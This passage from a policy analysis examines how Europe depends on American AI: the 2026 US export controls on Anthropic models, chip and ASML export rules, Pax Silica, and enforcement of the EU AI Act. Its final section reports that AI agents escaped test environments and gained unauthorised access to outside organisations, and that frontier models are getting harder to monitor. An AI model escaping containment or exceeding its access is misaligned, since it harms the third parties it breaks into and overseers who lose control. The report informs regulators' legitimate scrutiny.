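The Commission's public response was restrained. Regnier said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (the ability to act without relying on technology that others can withdraw) and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026).

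French politicians went much further. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the order a "kill switch" and said it disproved the claim that Washington would never disrupt Europe's digital services. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", while Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for Mistral. Gabriel Attal, a centrist presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without the models because they were a cybersecurity risk, although giving them up would also have weakened its defences.

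Many Americans objected too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter on the *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capabilities, and whether the department had followed the consultation process the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision. According to S&P Global, he said the government had assessed the risks itself and that "is informed" letters did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

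A former US official told The New York Times that the policy was "absurd" because it allowed exports of advanced AI chips to China but prevented Canadians from using a leading model inside the United States. The American critics mostly wanted a fairer procedure and worried about their own industry, whereas the French politicians objected to depending on any American procedure. A better American law might therefore satisfy the American critics without reassuring the French politicians.

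### Was it aimed at Europe?

Calling the order a kill switch implies that the US government can cut Europe off and that it meant to do so. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) accepts the first claim but disputes the second, arguing that the order singled out foreigners only because the law offered no quick way to restrict everyone. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users, including Americans. When the company refused, they had no obvious law for recalling an AI model at home. The president's emergency economic powers require a largely foreign threat, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to stopping it. Export controls were available immediately, but they work by restricting foreigners.

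The choice of target also suggests a domestic dispute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had comparable abilities, yet Europeans could keep using it. A government trying to pressure Europe would have had good reason to restrict both models. There is also no sign that the US government asked Europe for anything in return for access. It was, however, in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, publicly celebrated the order.

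Christakis also stresses that the shutdown cut off Americans along with everyone else, but access was not restored equally. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations after 30 June. The list may reflect which organisations Anthropic was already working with. Even so, officials could exempt organisations by name, and on Techzine's account they did not use this power to help allied cyber agencies.

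The evidence suggests that the cut-off was a side effect of a domestic American dispute, but this should only partly reassure European governments. If Washington had cut off access to win a concession, Europe could have made the concession or threatened to retaliate. Neither would have helped much in a dispute between the administration and a company in San Francisco. A government estimating the yearly chance of a cut-off therefore has to count accidental cut-offs as well as coercive ones, and good relations with Washington mainly make the coercive ones less likely.

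### What the withdrawal cost Europe

The immediate damage was probably small. The controls lasted 18 days and began only three days after Fable 5 went on the market, so few companies could have come to rely on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and open models were only months behind. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, argued a week into the shutdown that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable and that most European businesses did not need the most capable model.

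Cyber defence was the main exception, but Europe had little access to lose there. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order had cut ENISA off, but an ENISA official had said earlier in June that the agency did not yet have active access. The order more likely interrupted negotiations than existing access. Some early American users, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout.

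Europe's best substitute for Fable 5 was also American. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the US government's request. For a few days, most Europeans could use neither model. They still had GPT-5.5, but an order covering several developers would have left them with weaker open or European models.

Shamir noted that European public services and critical infrastructure did not yet depend heavily on American AI models, which made the June order less disruptive. A shutdown after years of automation could do much more harm.

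### Licensing in practice

Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order invites developers to show their most capable models to the US government before anyone else. Officials use a classified threshold to decide which models qualify. The scheme is officially voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

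The action against Anthropic made such requests much harder to refuse. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

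The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing without a law. Companies don't have to apply for permission, but they have seen what happened to the one that refused a request. The center is progressive and often criticizes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its rules for the voluntary scheme in early August but, according to The Information, was still refusing to release information about them in early November.

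So far, the system has caused delays but no lasting bans. Approval for GPT-5.6 took 12 days, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. A two-week delay per model is mostly a nuisance for Europe, but the published rules don't limit how long a delay can last or require officials to explain it. European customers are not allowed to read the approval standards, so they cannot plan around them.

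Even a short delay gives American organisations a head start. Suppose an American bank can use a new model to look for flaws in its systems two weeks before a German bank can. If it finds a flaw in software that both banks use, the supplier can repair it for both. But the American bank will not find the flaws in the German bank's own systems, which remain exposed to anyone else who has a similar model.

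The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace this system with a law that would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for something similar days before the order, including safeguards against political favouritism. Such a law would make American decisions more predictable, but it would not by itself give allies a say, so the EU would still have to negotiate for early warning or an exemption.

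### What European bodies can use now

On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which it received within about a week of release. It already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

| Model | Access in the United States | Access in Europe |
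|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General release on 9 June, withdrawn from 12 to 30 June | The same |
| Mythos 5 | Selected organisations, with a break from 12 to 26 June | ENISA confirmed as a tester in September, for defensive use only |
| GPT-5.6 | Selected partners from 26 June, broad launch approved on 8 July | ENISA received the Cyber version before September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released on 3 September | ENISA had access within about a week |
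| Mythos 5.1 | Restricted release | ENISA did not have access in September |

Techzine reports that the British government's AI institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 either, although it was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos. A close relationship with a developer evidently does not guarantee access to its next model. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and invited cybersecurity and biomedical organisations to apply for access.

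ENISA waited much longer for access to Mythos than the June controls lasted. Anthropic took almost two months to offer access, and the remaining delay of more than three months included negotiations and European preparations as well as the controls. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI also suggests that a developer's willingness to give access can matter as much as government policy.

The Commission is trying to make the process faster. In July it announced a plan for a European blueprint on access to advanced models for cybersecurity, due by the end of 2026. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*, the blueprint will explain how developers can grant access, and it will include contingency measures in case a company or foreign government withdraws it. The Commission and ENISA are also building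 a secure testing platform, and they may buy access jointly with member states. If these preparations had existed in June, ENISA might have started testing sooner, but they cannot force an American company to supply a model that its government forbids it to export.

### Models that stay inside the company

American developers could also deny Europe access by never releasing their best models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

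Companies may also have commercial reasons, besides safety, to restrict access to a model. Computing power is scarce, and Shamir reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from a competitor. If a model can speed up AI research, a company may gain more by using its chips for that than by answering customers' questions. It could still earn money by selling the model's output, such as software or designs for new medicines. A European drug company might then have to compete with products from a model that it could not buy access to.

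A company's decision not to sell a model would be harder for Europe to contest than an export control. Europe would have no order to challenge in court and no licence to apply for, and its officials might not know that the model existed. The EU's market would also give it less influence, because the company would have no European sales of that model to lose. The EU could still threaten the company's sales of older models, but this would hurt European customers too.

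Internal models also make Europe's technological gap look smaller than it is. If American companies kept their best models internal for a hypothetical nine months, Mistral's estimated lag of 6 to 12 months would really be 15 to 21 months. The faster AI improves, the more a delay of that length would matter.

Developers have commercial reasons not to keep their best models secret permanently. They need revenue to pay for their chips, and a developer that withholds its best model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after announcing Mythos, which suggests that restrictions can be temporary. The Axios report describes a debate among employees, not a decision to stop releasing frontier models.

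American businesses outside the laboratories would lose access too, so the main division would be between the developers and everyone else. But the US government would be better placed than European ones, because it can ask to examine a company's models and has shown it can punish a refusal. European governments could have to ask Washington what the models can do and ask the companies for permission to use them.

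## Chips, chipmaking machines and supply-chain alliances

A European company can run an open model on its own computers instead of relying on an American developer's servers. It will still need chips that an American company designed, and the US government can restrict those too. But only the Dutch company ASML can supply the machines needed to make the best chips. Europe looks most able to put pressure on the United States in this part of the supply chain, although doing so would be difficult.

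### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule. It limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, mainly to stop China from obtaining them through other countries. The top tier, which could buy chips almost freely, included 18 close US partners, ten of them EU members, such as France, Germany and the Netherlands. The bottom tier, which could buy almost none, included China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. All other countries, including the remaining 17 EU members, were in the middle tier.

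Between 2025 and 2027, a middle-tier country could import a total of about 50,000 H100s, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, or the equivalent in other chips. Elon Musk's xAI already had about 100,000 in one American data centre. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and a government could double it by signing a security agreement with the United States. Large cloud companies that met American security standards could also place up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. Poland could therefore still have had a very large data centre, but probably only if a company like Microsoft or Google had built it.

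The rule also covered model weights that developers kept private, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer would generally have needed a licence to copy such weights to a data centre in Warsaw, but a customer there could still have used the same model running in Virginia. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further, because it stopped foreigners from using the models at all.

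In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Calcara and Meyers (2026) called the rule probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI. They made that judgment two months before the order against Anthropic. The tiers supposedly reflected how well each country could prevent smuggling, but Poland and the Baltic states were in the middle tier despite their strong support for American security policy.

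The Commission objected mainly that the rule would restrict trade within the single market. American export law still applies to a chip after its first sale, so a German company would have needed American permission to move its own chips to a subsidiary in Prague. Under EU law, goods should move between Germany and Czechia without such barriers. The rule also gave companies a reason to build their data centres in the ten favoured countries, which would have widened the gap between richer and poorer members.

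On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule had "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, but put little emphasis on the damage to relations with allies. European governments got what they wanted mainly because American companies also opposed the rule.

### What governs chip exports to Europe now

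The administration did not replace the tiers with new country quotas. Older rules still require licences for advanced chips going to China and other countries of concern, or to companies headquartered there, but not for sales to most European buyers. In 2025 the Commerce Department added guidance for exporters on preventing smuggling. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages exports to allies, and the EU has pledged to buy American AI chips as part of a trade deal.

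These rules are generous to Europe but could easily change. In November 2025 Trump said that Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell series, would be for American companies only, which contradicted the Action Plan. A month later he said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a slightly older chip, to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Calcara and Meyers attribute these reversals to three competing aims: keeping technology from rivals, favouring American industry and winning concessions in trade talks. A European government can reassure American officials about smuggling, but that won't help if a restriction is really meant to give American companies an advantage.

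Europe can also suffer from American export controls on China. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its controls to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms on its blacklist. China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and European companies lost supplies too. Trump and Xi Jinping suspended both measures for a year, and the EU had no formal role in that decision.

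Congress may make the rules stricter. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are, which could affect European data centres. Another, the MATCH Act, concerns ASML.

### Europe's chokepoint

Manufacturers make every leading AI chip with ASML's best machines, which print circuits using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A powerful laser from the German company Trumpf hits about 50,000 drops of molten tin every second, turning them into a hot gas that gives off the light. Extremely smooth mirrors from Zeiss, also German, direct the light onto a silicon wafer.

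ASML also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which pass the light through a thin layer of water to print finer patterns. A chipmaker can produce even smaller features by exposing the same wafer several times, although this is slower and wastes more chips. In 2023 the Chinese company SMIC made a fairly advanced chip for a Huawei phone without EUV machines. The United States has therefore extended its restrictions from ASML's newest machines to its older ones.

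| Date | Restriction on ASML's sales to China | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No EUV machines | The Netherlands, after American lobbying |
| September 2023 | Licences for newer immersion machines | The Netherlands, after talks with the United States and Japan |
| Late 2023 | Licences for two older immersion models going to advanced factories | The United States |
| September 2024 | Dutch licences for the same two models | The Netherlands |
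| Proposed in 2026 | No immersion machines at all | The US Congress |

The dispute over the two older models shows how little freedom the Dutch government had to set its own policy. The United States first controlled them under its own law, because they contained American parts. The Dutch government then introduced its own licences for them, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government regained control over each decision, but only after it had adopted the American policy. Calcara and Meyers add that American officials pressed for limits on the parts and chemicals that Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF supply.

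### The foreign direct product rule and the MATCH Act

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. If the Commerce Department applies it to a type of machine, a Dutch company may need an American licence to sell that machine to China, even if the machine never enters the United States. In December 2024 the department wrote a version of the rule for chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and more than 30 other countries. The exemption rewards countries that have controls of their own, and the department can withdraw it if those controls are too weak.

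The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill, would direct the administration to seek matching controls from allies by a deadline, including a ban on servicing machines in listed Chinese factories. If the allies refuse, the United States could impose the restrictions itself (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). The Commerce Department can currently loosen the controls on its own, but under the bill it would need a new act of Congress (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*).

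The US House of Representatives (2026) published a somewhat softer version in June as a proposed amendment. Under it, officials would normally refuse export licences but could make exceptions, and servicing would require a licence. The administration may want stricter limits. In August, TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cited a Dutch report that the administration was preparing to press the Netherlands to ban almost all ASML sales to China.

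ASML earned around 30 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025. The machines the bill targets account for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue in 2026 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). ASML spent about 15 per cent of its sales on research in 2024, so the revenue at risk is larger than its research budget. It could sell some of the machines elsewhere and wouldn't have to pay to build the others, but losing this much revenue could still slow the development of machines that American chip designers need.

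Servicing may matter even more than sales. ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' factories because the machines need constant maintenance, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Without maintenance, machines that China already owns would gradually stop working. Supporters of the MATCH Act consider this its greatest benefit. But Chinese factories also make many of the ordinary chips in cars and household appliances. When China blocked exports of chips from the company Nexperia in 2025, carmakers around the world had shortages within weeks.

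The Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in June to argue that the existing restrictions were enough. Days earlier, ASML had denied an American accusation that one of its most advanced machines had reached China. The United States has published no evidence for the claim.

### Could Europe use ASML against Washington?

If the United States again cut off Europe's access to frontier models, the Netherlands could respond by blocking ASML's exports. A ban on sales to the United States would hurt Intel and delay new American factories, but it would barely affect the supply of AI chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. To put much pressure on Nvidia and its customers, the Netherlands would have to block ASML's sales to TSMC. That would punish Taiwan for an American decision and deprive Europe of the same chips.

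A ban on new machines might also take a year or more to hurt American AI companies. Withdrawing ASML's maintenance staff would work faster but be far more destructive, since TSMC makes the processors in most of the world's phones and computers as well as its AI chips. European governments might credibly threaten this if the United States did something extreme, but not over a two-week delay to a new model.

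The United States could also stop ASML from making machines. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, a San Diego company that develops and builds light sources for its EUV and DUV machines. ASML owns the factory, but American export law still applies to what it ships abroad. If the Commerce Department blocked those shipments, ASML could finish only the machines for which it already had parts. Replacing Cymer would be very slow, because its technology took decades to develop. Each side could therefore do serious damage to the other, though ASML would probably be in trouble long before TSMC was.

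The Netherlands would decide whether to restrict exports, since member states issue export licences. The EU could in theory impose restrictions by qualified majority under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows countermeasures against a country using economic pressure to change EU policy, but other members would be asking the Netherlands to risk its most valuable company. Germany would have to accept losses at Zeiss and Trumpf, and Poland and the Baltic states would worry about losing American military protection. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main strategic levers give it limited influence.

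The Dutch government could take the milder step of refusing further restrictions on China. The United States could then apply the foreign direct product rule, but it would have to enforce it against ASML, whose staff, records and factories are mostly in the Netherlands. The company would also have a strong reason to replace its American parts, which would weaken American control in the long run. The MATCH Act directs American officials to try diplomacy before unilateral measures, which suggests that Congress sees some value in Dutch cooperation. ASML can therefore help Europe bargain over policy towards China, but it offers much weaker protection against losing access to American AI.

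### What Pax Silica members agree to

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that coordinates on AI and semiconductor supply chains. Seven countries signed its declaration when it began in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) lists 25 signatories by August 2026. The members aim to depend less on vulnerable suppliers, above all Chinese ones, and to invest more in one another's production.

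The *Pax Silica Declaration* is mostly a statement of principles. It describes reliable supply chains as "indispensable to our mutual economic security" and calls for AI systems that members can trust. The declaration is not legally binding, so a member cannot use it to demand chips or access to a model.

The United States has also promised money, but not much. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. That would cover about six days of computing capacity at the rate Anthropic agreed to pay in May. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026).

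The EU attended the launch only as a guest. In April 2026 it had still not joined, although Sweden and Greece had. Calcara and Meyers could not tell whether Washington had excluded the EU or European governments had chosen to stay away. The Netherlands held off because it did not want to join an American initiative that bypassed the EU. In late June the Dutch government and the Commission signed on the same day, and Germany joined that week.

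The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as a way to strengthen supply chains, create opportunities for European companies and contribute to technological sovereignty. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, called digital sovereignty a trap in an essay published the day the Netherlands signed. In an earlier speech at the Hudson Institute, he said that American-led systems must become "the global default". The Commission wants Pax Silica to reduce Europe's dependence on China without increasing its dependence on the United States, while Helberg wants Europe to build on American technology.

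France has been the harshest critic of Pax Silica within the EU. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) cites a Euronews report that France called it an attempt to "colonize Europe". Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in such disputes, but the objection fits France's long-standing support for European alternatives.

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to favour growth over strict regulation. Pax Silica, which began with minerals and chips, had therefore expanded to AI regulation, where the EU and the Trump administration disagree most.

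### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the United States signed a more ambitious text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the EU nor any of its members signed that day.

Others may also sign the US-led declaration on AI supply-chain security. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), cited a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign that week. The Netherlands, at least, did not sign then. Shortly before a parliamentary debate planned for 10 December, De Leeuw and Rezvani wrote in *Nederland slaapwandelt de Amerikaanse AI-hegemonie in* that it was about to sign but had not yet done so.

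The signatories agree to protect two broad groups of assets, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge that could give a hostile country a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national rules against undue access, influence or control, and propose five working groups on subjects including supply chains, security and "pro-innovation" policy.

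Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments had concerns about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and their freedom to regulate. Vague definitions matter in disputes like the one over ASML because almost any advanced machine could give a rival some economic leverage. If the Netherlands signed, an American official could argue that it had already agreed to protect immersion machines from China. The declaration creates no joint list of controlled products or binding export restrictions, so the Dutch could still refuse, but they would find it harder to object in principle.

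"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The declaration could therefore cover the supply chain of an ordinary chatbot if it uses the American meaning, whereas the usual meaning would limit it to systems that may not exist yet. EU law uses other categories, such as general-purpose AI models, so European officials could not easily tell which of their rules the declaration might affect.

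The third concern, which follows from the other two, is that broader definitions would give the United States more European policies to criticise as inconsistent with the declaration, from AI regulation to decisions about who may invest in a port. In Panama, for example, the State Department is planning a system that would combine shipping and customs data and use AI to decide which cargo deserves closer inspection. It has said the funding could later cover other countries. When the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, Helberg mentioned the port of Rotterdam. If Rotterdam adopted such a system, the EU would have to settle who could see its data and who could correct the AI's mistakes.

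### Mutual dependence or one-sided dependence?

Supporters of these alliances argue that the United States needs Europe too much to treat it badly. In an article for CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic relations, Ryan Fedasiuk points to less well-known parts of the supply chain. American data centres need turbines, transformers and switchgear from companies such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, and three European companies hold 65 per cent of the undersea cable market. Fedasiuk therefore recommends "selective sovereignty", in which Europe would make itself essential in two or three areas instead of trying to copy the whole American AI industry.

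These products give Europe some influence, but less than ASML does. Siemens Energy has a backlog of $160 billion and is sold out of some turbines for seven years, so American buyers would notice if it stopped supplying them. But American and Japanese companies also make large turbines, and data centres that already have their equipment would keep running, so a cutoff would mostly slow American expansion.

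Critics think the dependence is largely one-sided. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a common chip policy reduces its bargaining power, and that the United States treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage. De Leeuw and Rezvani object that the Netherlands joined with almost no parliamentary debate, because a declaration, unlike a treaty, does not need parliament's approval.

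Events in 2026 mostly support the critics. Britain, Japan and South Korea were founding members of Pax Silica, but the June order against Anthropic covered their citizens too. The Netherlands joined that month, partly to show Congress that it was a reliable partner, but by August the administration was reportedly preparing to demand tighter limits on ASML. Membership may have influenced American officials in ways that are not public, but it did not visibly protect these countries.

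Joining is still defensible. Membership commits the EU to little, because the declaration isn't binding, and it gives the EU a chance to influence the working groups before they settle on common practices. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, accepts that the initiative is unfocused and centred on the United States but defends it as the best available forum of its kind. Europe also shares the American interest in depending less on Chinese minerals. The danger is that European governments might treat membership as a substitute for guarantees of access, which it does not provide.

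### Proposals for a deeper partnership

In the RAND study of July 2026, Giambertoni proposes a more durable arrangement, a strategic AI partnership in which the two sides would formally align their resources, rules and incentives so that each gained capabilities or influence it could not efficiently get alone. The partnership would also offer some of the protection Europe currently lacks against sudden political or commercial changes.

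Giambertoni recommends starting immediately on compatible testing, so that developers don't have to repeat the same work for each government, and on a more resilient supply of lithography machines. Giambertoni considers the export controls on ASML necessary even though they hurt its research. A partnership could therefore pair restrictions on sales to China with support for that research, so that the company doesn't bear the whole loss.

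Three further projects would depend on how the AI market changes. Giambertoni suggests watching the performance gap between closed and open models, and whether general-purpose or specialised AI earns higher profit margins. If open models catch up and specialised products earn most of the money, Europe's industrial companies and their data could become more valuable partners. If a few closed models stay far ahead, Europe will have less to offer and more need for guaranteed access.

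Calcara and Meyers doubt that a grand agreement is feasible for now, because American policy is unpredictable and EU members disagree about China. They suggest regular talks to avoid surprises, joint planning for Chinese retaliation, and cooperation on older types of chips, where both sides fear that cheap Chinese products will drive out other suppliers. These steps are more realistic but would not have prevented the diffusion rule or the order against Anthropic.

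A partnership could prevent such measures only if it limited what the US government can do to its allies, for example by requiring notice before a new restriction or exempting allied cyber agencies. American officials have little reason to accept such limits while they can get Dutch export controls through pressure alone. They would have more reason if the pressure began to fail because ASML replaced its American parts or European governments agreed to negotiate over chips together.

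## European rules for American AI companies

Europe has little control over the supply of AI, but it can set conditions for selling AI in its large market. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models apply to every developer that sells in the EU, including American ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules and to demand that they take a model off the European market. By early December it was reportedly preparing its first formal investigations, into OpenAI and Anthropic.

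### What frontier developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning advanced capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

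The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per model weight for each token, or small piece of text. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion = 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the threshold.

Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is safe despite its size, and that the Commission can update the threshold as technology changes. The Commission can also add smaller models to the list because of their capabilities or number of users. It needs that power because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Distillation, for example, can make a small model below the threshold nearly as capable as a large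 one.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The EU's AI Act sets out developers' safety and security duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns those duties into procedures. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter write a framework explaining which risks they test for and how much risk they will accept. They send the AI Office a report on each new model and normally let outside evaluators test it. They also have to send a first report within five days if a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if it contributes to a serious disruption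 of critical infrastructure.

Most of the large American developers signed the Code. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Code is voluntary, and developers can demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not create a legal presumption of it. Meta therefore has the same duties as Google but must work out for itself how to satisfy the AI Office.

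### From questions to fines

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Discuss a developer's practices informally | Regular talks since 2025 |
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 developers, with further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic |
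| Evaluation | Test a model, or have independent experts test it | None announced |
| Request for measures | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue and use its formal powers if that isn't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Before the Office evaluates a model, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states. A panel of 60 independent scientists can alert the Office to a systemic risk.

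If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the developer can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding and close the matter. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a developer can be fined just for refusing a request, denying access to its model or giving misleading answers.

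The maximum fine is large but affordable for a leading developer. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $25 billion at the start of 2026, so a fine of 3 per cent would be about $750 million. Google's parent company had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so its limit would be above $10 billion. For Mistral, 3 per cent of revenue would be only about $12 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. That is over 4 per cent of its revenue, a higher share than any large American company could face.

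Removing a model from the market would hurt a developer more, but it would also hurt European customers, who would lose access as they did in June 2026, this time because of a decision in Brussels. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission could restrict a model in "extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

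The AI Office is also small. It has 140 staff members, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

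### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to a wide group of developers. Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) dates them to 24 August, while Stan (2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*) gives 1 September. The questions were mostly about safety and copyright, and developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional ones.

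By then the AI Office had a more urgent problem, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

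*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both developers voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Commissioner Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers test models in environments the models cannot escape.

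In November the Commission asked the two companies for more detail, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

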